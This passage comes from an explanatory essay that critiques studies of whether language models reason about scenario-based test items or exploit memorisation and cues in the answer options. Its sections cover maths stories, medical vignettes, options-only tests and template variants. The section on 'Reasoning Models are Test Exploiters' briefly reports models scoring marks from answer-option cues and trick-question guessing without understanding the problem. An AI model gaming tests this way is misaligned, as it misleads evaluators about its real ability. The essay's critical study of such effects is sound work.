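Models may do worse because the story disguises a problem they have memorised. AIME problems and their solutions are all over the internet, and a model that recognises a problem about triples may not recognise it when it is rewritten about drones. The study has no direct control for this, such as newly written problems in both forms. However, the version of o1-mini it tested is from September 2024, five months before the 2025 contest, so it can't have memorised the answers to that contest's problems. Its score still fell, from 12 of the 30 original problems to 10 with Scenario Grounding and 7 with Complexity Scaling.

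Putting a problem into a scenario may take away the benefit of a familiar format. Models learn from thousands of problems written in the terse style of a contest, and some of their skill may be tied to that style. Results from AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B hint at this. Its developers made it by giving another reasoning model of the same size further training in mathematics. That training raised the score on the original AIME 2024 problems from 49 to 69 percent, but on the Scenario Grounding versions only from 40 to 49 percent.

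Cao and colleagues think instead that the models struggle to formulate the problems. They asked GPT-5 to classify the errors three models made on story versions of AIME problems that the models had solved in their original form. About 80 percent were formulation errors, and far fewer were errors of calculation or logic.

They then tested formulation separately. A model read each story and wrote out only the mathematical problem behind it, and o1-mini judged whether this matched the original. (Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators more than 90 percent of the time.) Let *F* mean that the formulation is correct and *R* that the model, when asked to solve the story, gets the right answer. The team calculated two quantities:

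- "necessity", *P*(*F* | *R*), the share of solved items that the model also formulated correctly
- "sufficiency", *P*(*R* | *F*), the share of correctly formulated items that the model also solved.

GPT-5 formulated 81.4 percent of the problems correctly on average, with a necessity of 85.6 percent and a sufficiency of 82.7 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the weaker model, the figures were 75.0, 81.9 and 64.9 percent. Its lower sufficiency means that a correct formulation was enough to solve the problem much less often than it was for GPT-5.

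GPT-5's results show that a correct formulation helps, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it is a prerequisite for success. GPT-5's necessity of 85.6 percent is only slightly higher than the 81.4 percent of its formulations that were correct. On the 120 AIME stories, it solved 78 of the 95 it formulated correctly (82 percent) and 15 of the 25 it formulated incorrectly (60 percent). For those 15, GPT-5 may have understood the story better when solving it than when only restating it, o1-mini may have misjudged some formulations, or GPT-5 may have recognised the contest problem behind the story.

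The training experiments are also ambiguous. Cao and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 on 50,000 ordinary mathematics problems, on 50,000 story versions, or on both. The largest model solved 39 percent of the AIME 2024 Scenario Grounding items after training on ordinary problems, 46 percent after stories and 53 percent after the mixture. It also solved more of the original problems after the mixture (57 percent) than after ordinary problems alone (50 percent). Practice with stories therefore helps, and it more than halved this model's gap between the original and Scenario Grounding versions of the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, the gap shrank only from about 17 points to 13. The model may have learned to formulate problems in general, or may have become used to the kind of story this method produces.

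The team also trained separate models only to formulate the problems, and passed their output to an ordinary model to solve. With these formulations, the 14-billion-parameter solver scored 25 percent at best, down from 58 percent when it read the stories directly. This suggests that formulation is not a self-contained skill that models can learn from examples.

Longer text is a third possible cause. The stories average 133 words for Scenario Grounding and 176 for Complexity Scaling, which is short for current models, so length alone is unlikely to explain much. Irrelevant details are a more serious concern. The instructions for Complexity Scaling required o1-mini to add some, such as a drone's wingspan or the colour of its packages. The study has no control that adds the same details to the original problem while still stating the mathematics explicitly.

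Finally, rewriting can introduce ambiguity. The drone story requires each step count to be "below" the threshold, while the original problem allows numbers up to and including 729 and has the answer 735. A solver who takes "below" literally excludes 729 and gets 422, which is correct for the story as written.

Another item describes two rectangular platforms by their length and width. To match the original problem, the length has to run from front to back on one platform and from side to side on the other, but the story omits this detail. The model DeepSeek-R1 treated length as running from front to back on both. Cao and colleagues present this as a typical misinterpretation, but it is a natural reading of the story. Such cases would inflate the share of errors counted as formulation errors.

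The checks make it unlikely that most of the stories are faulty, but two of the paper's examples have problems, so others probably do too. Human contestants' scores on the same stories would have helped show how many are faulty. The checks may also have favoured GPT-5 and Gemini, because reviewers looked for ambiguities in items that those models failed, but not in items that only other models failed.

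The study therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of stories, and the dates show that memorised answers can't fully explain it. The study can't separate the effects of formulation, unfamiliar style, irrelevant details and ambiguity. The Complexity Scaling result is also less surprising than it looks, because a problem with hidden conditions takes more steps than the original, and a solver who makes occasional mistakes will make more of them over more steps.

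### Vignettes in a prenatal examination

Medicine offers a comparison with newer models. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, took 125 questions from the examination that Chinese doctors must pass before they may screen pregnancies by ultrasound. In March and April 2026 they gave the questions to three models and two doctors. The chief physician had more than 15 years of experience in the field, and the attending physician had between five and eight. The main contrast is between three types of item:

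| Type of item | Chief physician | Attending physician | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Single vignettes (20) | 19 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Linked questions on one case (47) | 44 | 36 | 42 | 43 | 45 |

The models matched the doctors on factual recall, but on the vignettes the best model scored 25 percentage points below the chief physician and the other two scored 35 points below. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models have a specialist's knowledge but only an apprentice's clinical reasoning.

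Their results give reasons to doubt this. The linked questions also describe a patient and add information as the case develops, yet the models answered 89 to 96 percent of them correctly. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step format guides the models, whereas a vignette presents relevant and irrelevant details all at once. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by presenting the same case both ways. They also argue that a system that predicts one token at a time inherently can't represent a clinical case as an expert does, but exam scores couldn't establish that.

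The vignettes and recall items are not matched pairs, so they may differ in many ways besides the presence of a patient. The vignettes may cover rarer conditions, require knowledge that the recall items never tested, or have wrong options that are more tempting. Some may depend on Chinese guidelines that differ from practice elsewhere, which would favour a doctor who uses those guidelines every day. The study doesn't report how often the models knew the facts each vignette required, so some wrong answers may reflect missing knowledge.

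The human comparison is weak too. The attending physician scored 13 out of 20 on the vignettes, between Grok-4's 14 and the other two models' 12. If those scores mean that the models can't reason about patients, the same should apply to a practising specialist. The higher human score, 19, comes from one chief physician. Guo and colleagues describe the chief physician's lead over all the others as statistically significant, but the lead over Grok-4 is only five items. A gap like that would arise by chance about one time in 16, the same as GPT-5's five lost problems in ContextMATH. The study is a good reason to test models on vignettes separately from facts, but it is weak evidence that the vignette format caused the lower scores.

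### When familiar content helps

A scenario can also help a model reach the right answer. People often accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", the logic stays the same, but people are much less likely to accept the argument because their knowledge of students now helps them instead of misleading them.

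In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for this pattern in models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new items so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. On very simple inferences, content had little effect on accuracy for either people or models. On arguments like the one about students, both did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. On Wason's selection task, models generally did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was not quite statistically significant for two of the five models.

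Models might have picked up this habit by copying human mistakes. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, suggests another possibility, that they learned it because most of the text they have to predict is believable. In either case, a correct answer to a realistic item may come partly from what the model has learned about the world, and the item then overstates how well the model reasons.

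Researchers have since repeated these tests on newer models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used arguments about familiar categories such as dogs and labradors. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it recognised 97 percent of valid arguments as valid if their conclusions were plausible, but only 61 percent if their conclusions were implausible. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 95 and 93 percent. Its overall content effect, measured from 0 (plausibility has no influence) to 1 (plausibility decides every answer), fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

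Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, compared the accuracy of 14 models when logic and believability agreed and when they conflicted. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points for the best four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The 47-point difference is misleading. Most of the conclusions count as "unbelievable" because they are nonsense, so a model that rejected every argument without reading it would show a difference of about 52 points, and Llama 3.2 3B did reject most of them. This problem doesn't affect the results for the best four, because they got almost everything right.

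Results on the selection task are less clear. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested models on arbitrary rules and on rules about duties, such as a nurse's duty to wear gloves if there is blood. All nine models did better on the duty rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Even reasoning models showed large gaps. Qwen3-14B, for example, chose the right cards for 97.5 percent of the duty rules but only 52.5 percent of the arbitrary ones.

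The wording of the arbitrary items may explain part of that gap. In one item, the rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour. The cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green, and the expected answer is the spiral and the green card. But the sample prompt doesn't say that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other, as Wason's instructions would. The triangle could have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule. A careful solver could therefore reasonably turn over the triangle too, and would be marked wrong. On another arbitrary item, two reasoning models chose an extra card that the same reasoning could justify. The ambiguity here is in the abstract version, whereas in ContextMATH it was in the story.

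### Harder, easier or only longer

A scenario makes an item harder when the solver has to discover something that the plain version states, as with the drone thresholds and the forgotten tablets in the harder cough vignette. This difficulty is the purpose of the scenario if the test is meant to measure formulation. An unclear word can also make an item harder, but it doesn't make the item a better test.

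A scenario makes a question easier when what the solver already knows about such situations points to the answer. Naming the drug next to the cough, for example, helps anyone who associates the two. Knowing about drones doesn't help a model add up cubes, which may be why the stories in ContextMATH offered so little help to offset the extra work. The same familiar content can help one model and make no difference to another, as it did for Qwen3-14B with and without written reasoning.

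If a solver can ignore the scenario and still answer, as students could with the McGill pharmacology vignettes, the scenario only makes the question longer. A weak model might still lose some marks because of the extra text, but the lost marks would measure how easily it gets distracted.

One scenario can do all of these things. If familiar content helps a model get as many more items right as hidden conditions make it miss, its average score will be the same with and without the stories, even though the stories changed many of its answers.

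## Can models get the answer from the options, or without using the scenario?

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a scenario is a partial-input test. Researchers remove part of an item, such as the vignette, an image or the whole question, and measure how much of the model's score remains. Suppose a model gets 85 percent on a thousand vignettes like the one about the cough. Each has four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent. If the model still gets 45 percent when it sees only the options, it keeps 20 of its original 60 percentage points above chance without the vignette.

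If a model still scores above chance without the vignette, the remaining text contains clues. This doesn't show that the model relied on them when it had the whole item, since it may guess from them only when the vignette is missing. A fall to chance is ambiguous too. A model that had memorised the thousand vignettes might have nothing to recognise once they were removed, and would then fail the stripped version just as a careful reasoner would.

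### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on multiple-choice items, once with the full item and once with only the answer options. The items came from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC this way.

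On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better when they could see the question, so clues in the options can't account for their whole score. But on SuperGPQA, some weaker models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about the same with and without the question when they had to answer immediately. The question helped them noticeably more when they could reason first.

In one ARC item, test-takers choose what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

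Other successes were more impressive. The researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models and found that the models often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw, because it can take skill. They can't rule out that the models had seen these public items in training, though none of the guesses matched the real question word for word.

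Working out the question from the options takes reasoning, but scenario items are meant to test a different skill. All four options in the cough item can cause a cough, so a good guesser could work out what the question was about, and might then pick lisinopril because it is the odd one out. That guesser would have reasoned well, but without using any information about the teacher.

### Medical questions without their images

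Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical questions that pair a short vignette with an image such as a scan or photograph. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from the journal JAMA, and from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). The small fall on JAMA is to be expected from a model that reads the patient's history well, because clinicians who profiled the questions for the study judged that the text is mostly enough to answer them.

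The team also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. The text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and guessing among the five options would score 20 percent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the images and 37.7 percent without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is more sensible than guessing when the image is missing.

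To find out where the clues were, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell with each replacement and reached 20 percent, the score expected from guessing, when all four wrong options were new. With images, it rose to 90.9 percent, because the new options were easy to reject. The clues must therefore have been in the original set of options. Two explanations fit these scores. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one may stand out as the diagnosis most like the others. Or GPT-5 may have seen the questions online and recognised the lists of options.

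The study's evidence that models remember the position of the answer is less convincing. With the options shuffled, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without images, but eight more right with images. Shuffling shouldn't make a question easier, so a lot of the change may be noise.

These results don't show what a model does with an image when it has one, so the team took 40 questions and swapped in images that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 percent to 51.7 percent. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored at most about 17 percent, so GPT-5 was using them, though not reliably. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

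### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) kept the questions whole but based them on invented medical facts. A physician made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, and between them wrote 488 four-option questions. The tested models never saw the textbooks, so if they could only guess, they would score about 25 percent.

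The models averaged 63.8 percent. Two physicians, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, tried 100 of the questions and got 27 percent each. DeepSeek-V3, which the team studied more closely, got 70.1 percent with the full questions and 46.5 percent with only the options, so it kept nearly half of its lead over chance without the questions. Its written reasoning included the observation that highly specific answers are often correct in exams, and it applied information about real autoimmune diseases to the invented one.

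A model can reasonably apply general medical principles to an unfamiliar disease, as a doctor might. A bigger concern is that language models wrote the questions. A model may choose a correct option written by another model because of stylistic habits that a physician wouldn't notice, and using two models as writers doesn't remove the habits they share. Models might therefore do worse on similar questions written by human examiners. But the study shows that 25 percent isn't a safe estimate of what a model would score on a four-option test if it knew none of the facts.

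Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the Glianorex tended to score higher on MedQA, a set of mostly vignette-based questions modelled on the United States medical licensing examination. They suggest that some of the progress on medical benchmarks comes from better pattern recognition. That may be true, but a generally more capable model would do better on both tests anyway.

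### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the vignettes and removed the right answer. They drew 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice and confirmed it for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step:

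| Model | Original (of 68) | Modified (of 68) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of these falls to the wrong models, but the counts in its table are consistent. Only DeepSeek-R1's fall is small enough to leave some doubt about whether it was due to chance. If no question changed from wrong to right, chance would produce six changes all in the same direction one time in 32. If one question did, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 14.

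Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. On this view, a drop in performance suggests that the model was matching patterns.

They took the method from Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), who had applied it in *None of the Others* to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that has never been public. These researchers gave two reasons for changing the correct answer to "none of the others". First, the new answer is unrelated to the question in wording or meaning, so a model can't find it by association and has to reject every other option. Second, exams often include "none of the others" as a wrong answer, so a model that relies on what it has seen before will avoid it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) mentions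 a similar test from 2022.

### What does the fall measure?

Suppose an examiner makes this change to the cough item, so that the options are now acid reflux, pneumonia, heart failure and "none of the other answers". A model could correctly conclude from the vignette that lisinopril is causing the cough, not find it in the list, and choose reflux because the teacher has heartburn. It would then get the item wrong despite reasoning about the patient as well as before.

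To answer the original version, a solver only has to pick the best option. To choose "none", the solver also has to decide how good an answer must be to count as right, and find that every option falls short. Exam questions often ask for the "most likely" cause or the "most appropriate" next step, which encourages both people and models to pick the best option available. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 questions, which suggests that even an expert often can't say that "none" is clearly right.

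Sánchez Salido and colleagues' results suggest that reluctance to choose "none" explains much of the fall. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 66 percent on the English MMLU to 9 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so the model must have been avoiding the option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53 percent of its original score, falling from 86 to 40 percent, while the much weaker Llama 2 7B lost only 28 percent, falling from 40 to 29. If the size of the fall measured reliance on memory, Llama 2 would be the better reasoner, but it lost less because its original score was already low.

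When the answer was changed, the models lost about 50 percent of their original scores on the private exam, compared with 57 percent on MMLU. They had never seen the private exam's questions, so contamination can't explain most of the fall, though it may explain part of the difference between the two exams.

The effect also varies by subject. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" was correct. Performance dropped by 14.6 percent in mathematics and by 48.1 percent in business ethics. A solver can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it is missing. It is much harder to say that no option is correct in business ethics, where one may be better than the rest without being plainly right or wrong.

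Bedi and colleagues did not compare the models with people, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop in scores is specific to models, because good medical students might also lose marks on the modified questions.

A fall in accuracy shows that the model needed to see the right answer among the options to get some of the original questions right. It also shows that the model can't be trusted to say so when every option is wrong, which matters if a doctor asks it to choose between three diagnoses and the patient has a fourth. The patients were the same in both versions, so a fall doesn't show that the model would struggle with novel patients, although Bedi and colleagues suggest it does.

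Passing doesn't prove that a model reasoned correctly either. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that made a mistake in their reasoning and still chose "Something else" correctly. A model that gets a sum wrong may choose "Something else" only because its wrong result isn't among the options.

### Why did the reasoning models fall least?

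DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were the only reasoning models among the six. Greater knowledge doesn't explain their advantage, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as many of the original questions correctly as DeepSeek-R1, but got 23 of them wrong once they were changed, while DeepSeek-R1 got six wrong. Writing out steps doesn't explain it either, because all six models did that. The reasoning models may have been better at working out their own answer and checking each option against it, which would support Bedi and colleagues' interpretation.

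The reasoning models in the medical study may also have been more willing to choose "none". *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) gave models sets of options without the questions, including a "none" option that was correct a quarter of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56 percent of the time and other models 30 percent. The reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question in their written reasoning. In the medical study "none" was always correct, so a model that chose it because the question looked like a trick would have gained marks without understanding the patient.

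A test needs items where "none" is present but wrong to separate these explanations. Raman and colleagues included such items and let the models work on the question before seeing the options. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" on 58 percent of the items where "none" was correct and only 6 percent of those where it was wrong. So at least one reasoning model could tell the two kinds of item apart when it was given the question. Bedi and colleagues' design can't show whether the models they tested could too.

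*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) ran a looser version of the test on newer models. It asked ten models to rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer their own rewritten questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. The samples were small, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21. A model may also have left a correct option in the list when rewriting a question, in which case it was right not to choose "none of the above". The low scores suggest, but don't establish, that the difficulty persisted in models released after early 2025.

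### Answering without options

Asking for an answer in the model's own words avoids the problem of "none" and also removes the cues that options give to people. Raman and colleagues compared the two formats with 27 models and questions from 15 benchmarks, mostly about mathematics, science and general knowledge. To allow for lucky guesses, they calculated a quantity they call exploitation, which is equivalent to

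*E* = *A*ₘ − (*A*ₓ + (1 − *A*ₓ)/*k*)

where *A*ₘ is the accuracy with options, *A*ₓ is the accuracy without them and *k* is the number of options. The part in brackets is what the model would score if it answered whatever it could without help and guessed the rest. A model that gets 60 percent without options should get 70 percent on a four-option test. If it gets 90 percent, *E* is 20 points.

The researchers report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, and that reasoning models gained even more. But o3 can't have gained that much, because it scored 77.3 percent without options, which left at most 23 points to gain. Still, nearly every model did better with options than guessing could explain. Reasoning models sometimes needed the options to get a question right, and picking the option closest to their own wrong answer explained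 only about 23 percent of those cases.

Some of the gap may come from how the free answers were marked. A program compared each one with the known answer, and no model or person checked whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing. This method works well for numbers but badly for explanations, so the gap probably overstates how much the options helped.

Raman and colleagues also tried a format that avoids part of this problem. The model works out an answer without the options, then sees them and must choose immediately, so marking stays easy and the model has little chance to work backwards from the list. After correcting for clues in the options themselves, they found that all but one of the models tested this way did better when they could reason with the options in view from the start.

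Writing harder options is a less dependable remedy. Replacing the wrong answers with more plausible ones does lower scores. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1's score on MedQA fell from 92.5 to 81.9 percent after such a change. But Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models could still beat chance from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten options and more difficult wrong answers.

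### Cases revealed in stages

A doctor usually learns the facts of a case bit by bit. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, kept the options but broke 1,035 cases into pieces, which they showed to 11 models one at a time. In one condition the models saw the question and options at the start, with instructions to answer only when they had enough information. They could change their answer later. In the other condition the question came at the end. These are the percentages correct for three of the models on the 600 cases from MedQA:

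| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

The models gave more than 55 percent of their answers within the first two turns, and laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. Answering early did little lasting harm to GPT-5-mini's results, because it corrected itself as more of the case appeared. Med42, an older model with extra medical training, never fully recovered. Claude's percentages slightly overstate its performance because they exclude the 21.7 percent of question-first cases in which it gave no final answer.

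Self-correction of this kind is better evidence than a high score on the whole vignette that a model uses the scenario. The question and options stayed the same throughout, so the later details of the case led GPT-5-mini to correct many of its wrong answers.

Information added later in a conversation can also lower a model's score. Manczak and colleagues let models answer a MedQA question, then showed them a passage, presented as the result of a database search, that made a wrong option look more plausible. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2 to 13.5 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 92.5 to 47.8 percent. The models abandoned many correct first answers, which may well have rested on the right details. A low score at the end of a conversation can therefore reflect deference rather than a failure to understand the patient.

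In Fang and colleagues' test, the models received information in a fixed order, so they had to decide whether they knew enough, but not what to find out next. If the cough vignette were presented that way, a model would eventually receive the date of the first tablet, whereas a doctor would have to think to ask for it.

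## Do models still succeed when names, numbers and wording change?

One way to test for memorisation is to change only details that shouldn't affect the method, such as names, quantities or phrasing. A model that can solve the problem should do about as well on the new version, while one that has only memorised the original should do worse. This test is simpler than hiding a condition in a story or removing the right option, which also change what the solver has to do.

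Testers often write such an item as a template with blanks:

> A phone call from a [place] costs $[*a*] a minute for the first [*n*] minutes and $[*b*] a minute after that. How much does a [*t*]-minute call cost?

Here are two ways of filling it in:

| Place | *a* | *n* | *b* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone booth | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 60 | $31.00 |
| Hotel room | 0.80 | 15 | 0.30 | 40 | $19.50 |

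The solution to both versions is *na* + (*t* − *n*)*b*, which is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 in the first and 15 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.30 in the second. Remembering "$31" from a practice website doesn't help a model solve the second version.

But the template must require *t* to be larger than *n*. If *n* is 10 and *t* is 8, the call ends before the cheaper rate begins, and the solver has to notice that the second price is irrelevant. The question would then test whether a model spots a decisive change instead.

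A model that solves a problem with new numbers can't just be repeating a memorised answer, but it may still be following a familiar procedure. A model that has seen hundreds of phone bill problems with two rates can apply the same routine to any numbers. A model can also learn the routine from semantic duplicates, which are differently worded problems that teach the same solution.

### One school test in fifty versions

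The phone call example comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a benchmark that made this method popular. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics set GSM8K into templates and filled in each one 50 times. They gave the resulting 50 tests of 100 questions to 25 models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

When only the names changed, the models' scores on the original questions were close to the middle of their scores on the new sets. When the numbers changed too, average scores fell and varied more from set to set. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new set, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results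 as support for their hypothesis that models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

The spread between sets is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of getting any newly filled-in question right. Its scores on sets of 100 questions will then have a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst will typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than either gap that Mirzadeh and colleagues report. (If the model finds some templates easy and others hard, the expected gap is somewhat smaller.) They argue that a child who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names change. But any child who gets 80 percent of such questions right, and slips at random on the rest, would vary by about this much. The spread adds nothing to what the average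 score already says, which is that the model makes mistakes.

The fall in the average is harder to dismiss. For one model it could easily be luck, because the originals are a single set of 100 questions, and about one set in six will be more than a standard deviation above the average. If the 25 models were independent, 21 or more of them would do better on the originals by chance only about once in 2,000 times. But they aren't independent, since they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happen to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model will do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the old ones and checked that models could do arithmetic of that size, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. Memorised answers would also explain why changing the numbers lowers scores more than changing the names.

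In another experiment, they added remarks that sound relevant but don't change the answer, and the effects were much too large to be sampling error. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 percent, and o1-preview's also fell substantially. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the remark, generally didn't restore their scores.

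The models seem to have followed a habit here. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so subtracting the five is a reasonable guess about what the question-writer wanted, even though it misreads the question. Some schoolchildren would probably make the same mistake, and without their scores we can't tell how specific it is to models.

Models have improved since 2024, and GSM8K questions are now easy for them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on differently worded versions of the same questions. The median model scored 93.8 percent on GSM8K. Of the questions it got right in their original wording, it got 18 percent wrong in at least one other wording, and this share ranged from 8 to 82 percent across the models. Of the questions it got wrong in the original wording, it got 64 percent right in at least one other. The models did not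 do systematically better or worse on the original wording, so their scores don't seem to come from memorising the exact text. They could still be recalling memorised answers, since rewording a question doesn't change its answer.

### Marie Curie and Velra Tomsin

A phone bill has few details that a model could know in advance. But many scenario items involve real drugs, companies, laws or places, and a model may do well on them partly because it already knows the facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying the template method to whole documents.

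One study used 100 texts on well-known subjects, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and asked 12 questions about each, 1,200 in total. It also used ten fictitious versions of every text, with the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers replaced by invented ones. In a made-up example, the original might say that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, and a fictitious version might say that Velra Tomsin was born in 1852 and won the Orrel Medal in 1891. The models were always given the text, so in principle they didn't need any prior knowledge of its subject.

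Rules keep each invented text coherent. If an article says an accident had fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, and ages stay realistic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, questions and invented names. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours in total checking the drafts and changed almost half of the questions and answers. The team also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

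The 12 questions combine four types of task with three types of answer. One task is simply to find a fact in the text. The other three, which the team counts as reasoning, are arithmetic, working with dates and ages, and other inferences. The types of answer are:

- *Variant:* the answer changes with the details. How old did the winner turn in the year of her first prize? Curie turned 36 and Tomsin 39.
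- *Invariant:* the details change but the answer doesn't. Did she win the prize before she turned 40? Both did.
- *Refusal:* the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline to give one. What was the name of her first school?

Nine models answered all the questions about the real and the invented texts. The first two columns of figures give the percentage correct over all the questions. The last two cover only the reasoning questions with variant answers:

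| Model | Real details | Invented details | Fall on variant reasoning (points) | Wrong answers that matched the real-world answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
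| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

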